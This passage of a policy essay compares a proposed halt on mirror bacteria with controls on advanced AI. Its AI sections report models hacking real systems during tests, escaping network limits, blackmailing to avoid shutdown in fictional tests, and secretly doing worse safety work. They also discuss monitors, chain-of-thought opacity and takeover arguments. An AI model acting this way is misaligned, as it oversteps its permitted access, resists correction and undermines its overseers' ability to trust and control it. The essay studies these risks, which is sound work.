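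Some of the immune system would probably still work against mirror bacteria. The bacterium that causes anthrax has a coat made of right-handed amino acids, the form that is rare in proteins. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* reports that a vaccine based on this coat produced antibodies and helped immune cells to swallow the bacteria, so our defences can recognise at least some mirror molecules. The same paper says it would not be ideal to depend on this kind of response for survival, because the parts of the immune system that need cut-up proteins would probably stay inactive. Vaccines like the anthrax one might still be possible. The mRNA vaccines that companies developed so quickly for Covid-19 would not work, because they rely on our own cells to make the target protein, which would then have the ordinary handedness.

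Drugs and vaccines would protect some people, but nobody knows how many. The evidence on medicine therefore supports a weaker claim than the one about misuse.

### Protecting everything else

Plants also detect bacteria with receptors that depend on molecular shape, so Adamala and colleagues expect crops and wild plants to be vulnerable to mirror bacteria. Health services could not treat an infected forest. Breeders might engineer resistance into wheat or rice, but they could not do it for every wild species that an ecosystem needs.

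Scientists could also build mirror phages to kill the bacteria. The technical report, as quoted by Hanks in The Debrief, says these might reduce the bacteria's numbers but would have "little realistic prospect of averting these large and irreversible harms". One reason is that a predator with only one kind of prey starts to die out as that prey becomes scarce, which lets the surviving prey recover. Cooper and Sweere accept that phages could eliminate the bacteria from small or enclosed places, but they call control in the wider environment "close to hopeless".

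The most convincing part of the case that controls would fail is that people have never removed any well-established microbe from the world's soils and seas. This argument doesn't depend on detailed knowledge of mirror bacteria, but it applies only if they could become established.

The RAND strategy of July 2026 recommends treating countermeasures and resilience as "constrained contingencies". These are backups in case prevention fails, and having them would not make it acceptable to create mirror life. Kalra and colleagues also doubt that governments could wait and adapt, because there are few reliable warning signs and containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. Adamala and colleagues support research on detection and countermeasures, provided that the work is open and international and does not involve making mirror bacteria.

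Kalra and colleagues at RAND took the scientists' assessment seriously and worked out what governments should do about it, so their conclusion is not separate evidence of the danger. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety provided a better check. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) reports that the committee examined the analysis independently in 2025 and supported its key findings.

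### Could they spread at all?

The most serious scientific challenge came from Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues (2026). In *Ecological constraints to mirror life*, they modelled what would happen if mirror organisms entered an existing ecosystem. They found that a shortage of suitable food and competition from established species would severely limit growth under a broad range of conditions, and concluded that mirror organisms were "highly unlikely" to become widespread.

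Pla-Mauri and colleagues agree with Cooper and Sweere that mirror bacteria would be at a disadvantage in finding food, but disagree about whether escaping predators would make up for it. Ordinary bacteria also eat glycerol and the other nutrients without handedness, and could leave too little for a slow-growing newcomer. Whether the newcomer survived would depend on how far its death rate fell without predators, which nobody has measured. Models like these also apply better to lakes and soil than to the inside of a person, where a mirror bacterium would have few competitors for the food in the blood and could cause a terrible epidemic even if it never colonised the oceans.

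Experiments could narrow this disagreement without anyone making a mirror bacterium. Cooper and Sweere suggest growing ordinary bacteria on mirror nutrients, which should show how mirror bacteria would grow on ordinary ones. Researchers could also measure how well predators and immune cells deal with particular mirror molecules. If the ordinary bacteria starved on mirror nutrients, or the immune cells coped well, the case for a halt would be weaker. Tests on separate molecules, however, could not fully show how a whole organism would behave.

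Another critique, *Reflecting on chiral chimeric cancer and microbes*, predicts that pure mirror microbes would lack the metabolism to be a lasting threat. It presents hybrids as a greater concern because they would combine a mirror surface, which might hide them from the immune system, with ordinary machinery for digesting food and causing disease. If that is right, it is a reason to widen the halt rather than drop it, because a ban on organisms made entirely of mirror molecules might not cover hybrids.

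Other scientists doubt that anyone will make mirror life soon enough to matter. In *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026), one expert said they did not take the threat seriously at all because nobody had come close to making mirror life. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell, said that much of the discussion was speculative and that nobody knew whether such organisms would survive outside carefully controlled conditions. If mirror bacteria are impossible, banning them would give up almost nothing, so doubts about feasibility are a better argument against rushing a ban than against the ban itself. Those doubts matter more if a ban also stops useful related research.

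The US National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises a two-day workshop held in September 2025, where participants differed on how much of a threat mirror cells would be in nature. One speaker said that "significant evidence to inform threat assessments is lacking", and another thought it too early to choose measures for reducing the risk. The summary records individual views, not a consensus, but it shows that the agreement in the *Science* paper does not extend to everyone who has looked at the question.

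Many of the people making the case also work closely together. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that promotes discussion of the risks, requested the workshop. Eleven of the *Science* authors formed its advisory committee, and Sweere works for it. Their arguments may well be right, but this group's publications should not count as independent of one another.

The threshold model helps show how much the doubts matter. Suppose mirror bacteria would have a 1% chance of killing a billion people if nothing stopped them, that controls have an even chance of failing, and that a halt has an even chance of holding. The halt would then save 2.5 million lives on average. To outweigh that, mirror bacteria would have to save more than 2.5 million lives that no other method could. If the chance of catastrophe were one in a million instead of 1%, the halt would save only 250 lives on average,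 and a single useful medicine could save more than that. Pla-Mauri and colleagues' phrase "highly unlikely" could describe either probability.

To justify a narrow halt, the case against mirror bacteria has to show that the risk of catastrophe is more than negligible and that the bacteria would bring little benefit. On the present evidence it shows both, so it is strong enough even though it does not show that a catastrophe is probable.

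### What would stop and what would continue

Adamala and colleagues make a narrow proposal. They want to ban research that aims to create mirror bacteria or other mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards. They would also prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins large enough to build a cell. They suggest monitoring sales of the building blocks of mirror DNA, so that anyone who tried would face several difficult, expensive and slow steps.

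The proposed halt on mirror bacteria would add no new restrictions on making individual mirror molecules for research or medicine. These molecules could be useful as drugs because the body's enzymes cannot easily break them down, so they last longer. Most research on building ordinary cells from scratch would also continue.

Mirror ribosomes are a harder case, and the *Science* article does not mention them. A mirror ribosome could make long mirror proteins, including drugs, that chemists find difficult to assemble. It would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. At the National Academies workshop, Andrew Ellington suggested that it might be a red line, because he thought it could lead to a self-copying set of purified parts, which someone could then enclose in a membrane. Joel Schneider replied that significant technical hurdles might still lie between a mirror ribosome and a living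 organism.

Both could be right, since a step can be important without being the last one. But until someone shows that the remaining hurdles are low, the case for banning mirror ribosomes is weaker than the case for banning mirror bacteria, because a ribosome ban would give up more and prevent the danger less directly.

Some scientists worry that a broad ban would prevent useful medical discoveries, and Cara reports the view that safely managed research could still lead to important advances. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists weigh the risks of mirror life* reports that Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror enzymes, has called for more dialogue. In the same article, Kate Adamala, who led the *Science* paper, says that ordinary biology could provide any benefit of mirror biology. This goes further than her paper, which describes mirror molecules as worth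 pursuing. The paper's claim is easier to defend because chemists can already make those molecules without a mirror bacterium.

### What governments have done

The first major government measure, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on 20 July 2026. It bars federal agencies from paying for the "creation of mirror organisms", which it groups with experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. Researchers who break the rules and their institutions can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

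The policy has large gaps. It strongly encourages laboratories without federal money to follow similar procedures but cannot require it, and it says that stopping all such work in the United States would need further legislation. It does not mention mirror ribosomes. It also does not restrict purely computational research, so a scientist could still design a mirror genome on a computer. Agencies have until January 2027 to issue detailed guidance.

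Eleven days later, another RAND publication, *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), still described governments as having no policy on the subject. That was slightly out of date for the United States, but the American policy mentions mirror organisms only in two footnotes. The RAND strategy recommends much more, including treaties, legislation and early cooperation with China. It also recommends that the United States promise never to develop mirror life, even if the United States suspects that another country is doing so.

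### Why agreement came easily

Scientists have agreed about mirror bacteria unusually quickly. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) quotes John Glass, a synthetic biologist who signed the *Science* article, as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating them is a very bad idea. The workshop suggests that scientists agree less about the evidence than this remark implies, but even many sceptics have no particular wish to make mirror bacteria.

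The main reason is that a halt takes little away from anyone. In October 2025, Cuéllar and colleagues knew of no researchers trying to create mirror bacteria. No company sells them, and no patient or career depends on them. Their clearest use would be to manufacture mirror molecules, which chemists can already make. By contrast, when governments first discussed controlling nuclear weapons in 1946, the United States had already used two, and other countries could see the advantage of having their own.

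The long timescale also makes a halt easier. Scientists would be giving up something that is still ten to 30 years away, whereas a firm that closes a working plant has to dismiss its staff. Cuéllar and colleagues estimate that a determined effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might produce mirror bacteria sooner, so persuading the largest funders to refuse could delay them considerably.

The ease of the agreement is therefore weak evidence that mirror bacteria are dangerous, since people readily give up something they do not want. The agreement could also weaken if a company built a mirror ribosome and used it to make a successful drug. Patients and investors would then have a stake in the technology closest to a mirror cell, and scientists would find it much harder to agree on where to stop.

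## Can ordinary controls contain advanced AI?

People would lose far more by giving up advanced AI than by giving up mirror bacteria, which nobody has made and few scientists want. Companies already sell AI systems, other firms rely on them, and future systems may help cure diseases. A halt would therefore be justified only if there is a high chance that ordinary controls will fail or if their failure would cause an enormous loss.

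The chance that ordinary controls would fail may be quite different for misuse and for loss of control. Someone who uses AI to start a pandemic still has to obtain materials and do laboratory work, and other people can interfere at each step. In a loss-of-control scenario, the controls have to restrain the AI system itself, and a capable system might work against them.

### From advice to a virus

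Developers' first control on misuse is to train models to refuse harmful requests. They also run classifiers, separate programs that check conversations for signs of weapons work.

In an October 2026 reply defending Anthropic's record, Amodei said that the company has very strong biological safeguards because its trials of how much AI helps people with biological work gave concerning results, and because it has blocked potential attempts to use its models for bioweapons (quoted in full in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). But a safeguard like this can fail without anyone noticing. In August, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its chemical and biological classifiers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists.

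Companies also cannot monitor models that people have downloaded, which Kapoor and Narayanan estimate are at most a few months behind the best models. A method that Anthropic described in July 2026 might help. It is meant to confine dangerous knowledge to separate modules inside a model, which the developer can switch on or off. If this works well, a company could give vetted researchers the biology module and leave it out of models it publishes. Dangerous knowledge would then be easier to separate from the rest of the technology than Chin's account of AI hazards suggests.

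It is uncertain how much AI advice helps in a real laboratory. In 2025, an OpenAI model scored about 44% on a test of practical virology questions, while expert virologists averaged 22%. That summer the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks like those involved in making a virus. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, though this could have been chance. The trial is good evidence that a model can answer questions well without making a beginner competent. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a real effect, and AI models have improved a great deal since.

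The next control is DNA screening. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the genes of known pathogens and toxins, and can check who is buying. Screening works the same way whether the customer got advice from an AI model, a textbook or a colleague.

In 2023, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt, ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies to see which would refuse. Thirty-six companies sent them. No law required the companies to refuse. American policy has relied mainly on conditions attached to research funding. Under a 2024 framework, scientists with federal grants were supposed to buy only from companies that screen orders, but it did not cover buyers without grants. A May 2025 presidential order gave officials 90 days to replace the framework, and they missed the deadline.

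The screening software has improved faster than the rules. A team led by Microsoft reported in October 2025 that the software often missed harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. The team told the software's makers before publishing, as security researchers do when they find a flaw. The updated programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

Whether a 97% refusal rate is enough depends on what companies do after they refuse an order. If they only refuse, and each order has an independent 3% chance of being filled, someone who tries ten companies has about a 26% chance of getting at least one order filled. If the first company to refuse calls the police, the chance stays close to 3%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from reporting, which costs little, but someone has to require it.

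Attackers can also bypass the DNA companies if they already have access to a pathogen. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army laboratory mailed the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. His job gave him access to anthrax, so limits on access did not stop him.

Suppose that AI models refuse to help 90% of would-be attackers, screening stops 80% of the rest, and lack of skill defeats 90% of those who remain. One attacker in 500 would succeed. If better AI advice meant that lack of skill defeated only half of those who got past screening, one in 100 would succeed. Screening would then have to stop 96% instead of 80% to bring the figure back to one in 500. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a government could respond to a more capable model by strengthening a control at another step instead of banning the model.

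The biological evidence therefore best fits the meaning of "cannot work" in which a control exists but too few people adopt it. Laws that require screening and reporting are a more natural remedy than halting AI, and they would also stop attackers who never use AI. Governments would have a stronger reason to restrict AI models if they could not pass such laws in time, or if AI could design dangerous agents unlike anything on the screeners' lists. Someone would still have to make and test a new design in a laboratory, which gives others a chance to intervene, but nobody knows how much of that work better AI could make unnecessary.

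### Only one chance to get it right

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the usual ways of making technology safe will not work for superintelligent AI. They say companies grow AI models rather than build them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's answers score well, and nobody can read those numbers well enough to say what the model is trying to do.

Training also rewards behaviour, and many different aims can produce the same behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. Our ancestors came to like sweet food because it gave them energy, but we now drink sodas with calorie-free sweeteners. Someone who had watched only our ancestors eat would have struggled to predict that. In the same way, an AI could behave well throughout training and then pursue something quite different once it has new options. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with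 more resources and less interference, so a capable AI with slightly wrong aims would have a reason to resist correction.

The final step of the argument is that developers can correct an AI that is too weak to overpower people, but may not be able to recover from their first serious mistake with one that is strong enough. Safeguards that pass every test before an AI reaches that point may fail after it, as Irving also warned.

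Yudkowsky and Soares compare controlling advanced AI with the problems of space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. Space probes are hard to repair after launch. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because two teams used different units, a mistake that would have been easy to correct on the ground. Reactors can go wrong faster than people can react. At Chernobyl in 1986, the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the control rods briefly strengthened the reaction because of how their tips were made, a danger the operators had not known about.

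These comparisons show that engineering with only one attempt is hard, but people have managed it. The James Webb Space Telescope worked even though it had 344 parts or steps whose failure could have ended the mission, and it was too far away for any crew to repair. NASA's engineers understood the parts and could test most of them on Earth in similar conditions.

People have also made technologies work without understanding them well when they could try repeatedly. Engineers were building steam engines before physicists had a theory of heat, and they learned partly from explosions. A boiler explosion killed 58 people in a Massachusetts shoe factory in 1905, and two years later the state set up a board to write boiler rules.

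So neither poor understanding nor a lack of second chances is enough on its own to make ordinary engineering fail. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires both, and their claim that superintelligent AI combines them is plausible. A critic can argue that the first serious failure will not be final, as Hanson does when he says that an AI takeover of the world would require a very unusual jump in power. A critic can instead argue that we can contain a system without understanding it.

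### The insider who might be compromised

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, makes the second argument in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026). He accepts that nobody can trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or to the numbers inside it. He sets aside "the hard problem of alignment" and proposes treating a model like an employee with access to important systems, who might make a mistake or be working for someone else. Organisations have decades of practice managing such people by checking identities, limiting what each person can do, keeping logs and dividing up responsibility.

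His main rule is that the controls on what a model can access and do must sit outside the model. A bank, for example, could let an AI agent prepare payments while an ordinary program holds any payment above a set limit until a person approves it. The bank would not need to know the model's goals. Nadella traces the idea to a 1970s security principle that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. James Anderson set out that principle in a 1972 report for the US Air Force and added that the enforcing mechanism must be small enough to test thoroughly. A payment limit can meet that condition, unlike a large AI model.

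Nadella also wants tamper-proof records of every meaningful action, continuous tests that include attacks and failures, prompt disclosure of incidents, and a way for an authorised person to stop a model mid-task. He would not let any model verify its own work. He would assume from the start that the model is compromised, as the Idaho engineers do with networks, and he similarly advises keeping a few functions entirely out of the system's reach.

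Kapoor and Narayanan reached a similar position by a different argument. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes an AI's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. A highly capable system with no access to anything has little power, and people decide how much access to give it.

The insider approach is good at preventing forbidden actions but much weaker against harm an insider does within the rules. The anthrax scientist needed no special permission to handle anthrax. Companies will also use capable AI for work people cannot easily check, such as designing a chip or a drug, and limiting access does not stop a bad design that everyone approves. Human insiders are also easier to deter because they fear prison. Each is only one person, while a company can run thousands of copies of the same model, all with the same faults.

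The comparison is weakest inside the AI companies. According to the campaigner Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms Mowshowitz lists, Anthropic's model Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Amodei called this ordinary business. But an employee who helps train their own successor, and perhaps write the software that will supervise it, is not an ordinary insider. In his essay, Nadella mainly advises organisations that use AI and says much less about how developers should train it.

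His plan also requires that companies can see a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. He calls this non-negotiable, though he admits that the reasoning is not always faithful. Lindsey (2026), a member of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the chain of thought is becoming less useful. The team found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor through its chain of thought than an earlier model. The outer limits on what a model may do would still work, but people would have less warning before they needed them.

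### When tests reached the real internet

Several tests in 2026 showed how easily containment can fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models broke into other organisations' computers during tests of the models' hacking skills. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the tests, all built by an outside firm, connected to the real internet.

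Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what a model did. The search missed some relevant transcripts, and staff found the fourth incident, from January, in August while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. The scale of the search is reassuring, but using Claude to check Claude is hard to reconcile with Nadella's rule that no model should verify its own work.

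Whether these were failures of containment or of the models' aims matters for the argument. Anthropic told Congress that some of the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later walked this back, according to Calvin's list. By the end of August the company gave both explanations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two problems with the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. By then, the UK AI Security Institute had reported a separate case in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access.

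OpenAI had a similar failure in July, when an agent it was testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that the hack surprised OpenAI, which said in August that it would slow model development while it overhauled its systems.

These incidents resemble a laboratory accident in which someone makes a mistake and what escapes turns out not to spread. They do not resemble a takeover, because the testers had asked for hacking and deliberately removed the usual safeguards, and the companies could switch the models off afterwards. They show that the outer barrier can fail for mundane reasons and that a developer can take seven months to notice. They also gave both companies a reason to improve their controls before a more capable system escaped. Hanson expects this kind of learning, while Yudkowsky and Soares think the opportunities for it will eventually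 run out.

### Does good behaviour carry over?

If containment sometimes fails, it helps to have an AI that would not do harm even without it. Developers try to build one through alignment training, and the important question is whether a model that behaves well in training will also behave well in new situations.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best evidence that training can reduce misbehaviour in AI models. In earlier tests, Anthropic had put models into fictional dilemmas, such as learning that an engineer was about to shut them down, and some models blackmailed the engineer to prevent it. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. In the new experiments, the researchers trained older Claude models to give good advice to people facing ethical dilemmas. Although this training never put the models themselves in a dilemma, their misbehaviour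 on the fictional tests fell to about zero.

Explaining the reasons for good behavior seemed to matter more than giving examples of it. *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of the research, reports that in one comparison, training on good responses cut the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, while adding the ethical reasoning to those responses cut it to 3%. About 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of training that imitated the test. Training on cases like the test improved the test score but did not help on separate audits, so the researchers could use the audits to tell whether a model had learned something general or only the test.

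Anthropic's announcement, *Teaching Claude why*, adds that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. However, the break-in of January 2026 involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, a later model than Haiku 4.5. Good behaviour carried over to fictional blackmail but not to a hacking test that turned out to be real.

Lindsey's December update is more pessimistic. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found methods that generalize unusually well, while Lindsey describes what often happens. But a developer who wants to rely on training as a safeguard needs to know in advance whether that training will generalize well, and Lindsey's team is still studying that.

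New models can also bring new problems. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had secretly done worse work on some safety research, a problem an earlier model had hardly shown.

Evan Hubinger, whose 10% estimate of the risk of extinction came up at the start, called most models of 2025 "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones (evhub, 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*). Someone who can observe only current models could reasonably hold both views.

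None of these experiments tests what Yudkowsky and Soares doubt most, that good behavior will carry over to a model that could overpower its developers. Kutasov and colleagues moved a model from one situation to another without making it more capable. The run of perfect scores across a year of Claude models comes closer to testing this, but none of those models could have overpowered its developers.

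Properly understanding what goes on inside models would help settle the question, but researchers have become less ambitious about achieving this soon. Lindsey's team used to aim mainly to understand fully how models work, and now concentrates on research that could help with safety within 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith et al., 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind, where the interpretability team turned from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems where it can measure progress. These changes are probably sensible, but they mean that developers will have to rely for some years on controls that do not require a full understanding of models.

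Safety research could speed up if AI does more of it. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked on its own to improve other models' scores on public tests of ten kinds of failure, including deception and privacy violations. It found fixes for all ten that did not make the models less capable. But Anthropic notes that these tests are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour, and that it did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training. If they do, safety research could go much faster than Gan assumed.

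### Safe because it is weak

The best outside assessment of the current danger is METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models' misalignment causing a catastrophe was low. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim is correct. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the safeguards or the alignment training.

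The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples in the private version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication but did not remove anything, so the criticism probably reflects what the reviewers thought.

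Anthropic makes a similar argument. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment affecting all their behaviour is very unlikely. If such misalignment existed anyway, the company thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. For the worst case, then, Anthropic relies on the misalignment being improbable rather than on f, the chance that controls fail, being small. It also lists as a limitation the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly in larger models. The company called this risk "very low" in February and raised its estimate to "low" in August.

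METR has agreed with Anthropic's conclusions several times while criticizing the evidence for them. In May, METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, mostly because other evidence showed that the model could not do the work. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". In November, METR reviewed the conclusions about automated research in Anthropic's August report. It again found the risk low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for such research.

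That matters because outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it did not want to help its competitors. Outside scrutiny is possible, since METR could still publish its overall conclusions and four companies had taken part in its pilot study earlier in the year, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but a reader who doubts METR's judgement cannot check it.

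Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI would try to escape human control. When a model scores well on an alignment test, it is hard to tell whether the model is aligned or has only learned to do well on such tests. An auditor can check that a company followed its procedures without learning whether they work.

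METR's October review described the evidence as "far from adequate", but its best guess was that the models of July 2026 posed low risk. These findings would support opposite decisions depending on who bears the burden of proof. A developer that had to show its controls are adequate would fail, even if its models are probably safe. Advocates of a halt would also fail if they had to show that controls will not work, at least for the July 2026 models.

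### How long will the models stay weak?

If AI is safe mainly because it is weak, its safety depends on how fast it improves. METR tracks this improvement with a "time horizon", the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

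At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold a year, so 27 hours would become roughly 270, or nearly seven working weeks. METR's review of the July models came out three months after the date it covers, by which time the horizon would have almost doubled again.

A time horizon does not measure danger. It does not show how long an AI can work by itself, and people often overstate its precision, according to a note by one of its developers (METR, 2026). Most of the tasks used to measure it involve software and have checkable answers, unlike taking over a company or a country. The trend in time horizons could also slow, but it would have to slow a great deal before anyone could assume that next year's models will be too weak to be dangerous because this year's are.

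Suppose, using invented figures, that a model has a 5% chance of having aims that would lead it to cause a catastrophe, a 1% chance of being capable enough to cause one, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards. If these are independent, the risk is 0.025%. If later models have an 80% chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 2%, close to the 2.2% threshold in the earlier example. To keep it at 0.025%, developers would have to make alignment and safeguards together 80 times as effective. Even that might not be enough, because a more capable model would probably also be better at getting past safeguards.

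The table applies the earlier criteria for inadequate controls to this evidence.

| Reason to expect controls to fall short | Misuse through biology | Loss of control, current systems | Loss of control, more capable systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm spreads faster than people can respond | Met for a virus like the one that caused Covid-19 | Unmet so far | Unknown |
| One failure is enough and cannot be undone | Unknown, and depends on the virus | Unmet | Met if the system could overpower people |
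| Attack is lastingly easier than defence | Unknown | Unmet | Unknown |
| The control relies on understanding that nobody has | Unmet for DNA screening | Met for alignment training, unmet for outside limits | Met for alignment training unless research catches up, unknown for outside limits |
| The control shares the weakness it guards against | Unmet for DNA screening | Partly met, where AI monitors AI | Unknown, but likelier as AI does more of the monitoring |
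| Those who must adopt it have reasons not to | Met | Partly met | Unknown |
| Nobody can tell whether it is working | Partly met | Met | Met unless measurement improves |

More capable models would change the misuse column less than the loss-of-control columns. They could weaken refusals and reduce the skill an attacker needs, but the attacker would still need a DNA company to fill the order, and air filters would work as well as before.

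Current AI companies only partly fit the criterion about adoption. Competition for customers gives them a strong reason to move fast, but both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training after the incidents of the summer. Those incidents had embarrassed them in public. A company might be less willing to slow down for a danger that only its own staff had seen, or when a rival was about to overtake it.

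The unknowns in the last column are also likely to turn out the same way. An AI able to overpower people would probably act faster than people could respond, find weaknesses they had missed in outside limits, and mislead whatever was monitoring it. If no such system is near, most of those criteria will stay unmet and there will be time to improve the controls. Finding out how close developers are to building such a system is therefore more useful than counting how many criteria are met.

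## Can a halt be narrow or temporary, and would it hold?

When controls are not ready, developers can stop the dangerous part of their work, build the controls and then carry on. People arguing over catastrophe scenarios tend to overlook this option and present a choice between a permanent ban and no halt. Biologists took a middle course in 1974, when they stopped two kinds of experiment for about seven months.

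### The gene-splicing pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, phoned to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people. Berg could not rule that out, so he postponed the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a simple way to splice foreign DNA into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied, and many other laboratories would soon be able to do the kind of experiment Berg had postponed.

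In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, or that would splice in DNA from animal viruses. They urged caution about splicing in other animal DNA but did not ask anyone to stop. The pause would end when scientists understood the hazards better or had adequate ways of preventing the new molecules from spreading. The group admitted it was worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

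Berg's group said that nobody yet knew how to do recombinant DNA experiments safely, and thought that was reason enough to delay a few of them. They didn't try to show that containment would fail, which would have been much harder. Their claim was modest, and they asked for correspondingly little.

In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace the pause with rules that required stricter containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous. The rules combined physical containment, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, with biological containment. For the latter, Sydney Brenner and others proposed weakening the bacteria so that they could not live outside a laboratory. A few experiments, such as splicing genes from the most dangerous pathogens, stayed off limits. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter,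 now opposed the restrictions.

The National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into rules for its grant holders in 1976. Crippling the bacteria was harder than some had hoped, and Roy Curtiss's laboratory in Alabama needed more than a year to make a strain that met the standard. Meanwhile, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin tested the danger directly by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* in a high-security laboratory. They found that the bacteria were far less able to infect mice than the virus was. The institutes began to relax the rules in 1979 and exempted most experiments within a few years. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria.

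Nobody has traced an epidemic to these experiments, but that doesn't mean the pause prevented one. The danger was probably small all along, and Watson may have been right that the rules were excessive. The better reason to admire the pause is that it delayed only a few experiments by seven months when nobody could say how large the danger was, and the rules were loosened as evidence came in.

The pause also held, as far as anyone knows, but a pause was easier to maintain in 1974 than it would be for AI today. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on government grants, and no company was selling anything made this way.

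Once money was at stake, people looked for ways around the rules. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard wanted to clone the human insulin gene, which then required the highest level of containment, so they flew to a British military laboratory that had it. Genentech, a new company Boyer had co-founded, avoided the strictest rule by building the gene from chemicals instead of taking it from human cells, and succeeded first. Neither was reckless, since Gilbert's team worked under the required containment and Genentech knew exactly what it was making. But within two years, a rule written around particular methods had led a company to choose a different one.

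### A company stops itself

OpenAI has twice used the same reasoning on itself. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it paused one stage of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published that August, OpenAI said it would keep its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. Like Berg's group, OpenAI was waiting for evidence that its safeguards were ready, without claiming that they could not work.

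The new safeguards held for about a month. On 20 September, during a test, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access got around the network limits and sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI again paused the training of its most advanced models, Kahn reported in Fortune (*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, 2026). It would not restart until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had looked for others by attacking its own system.

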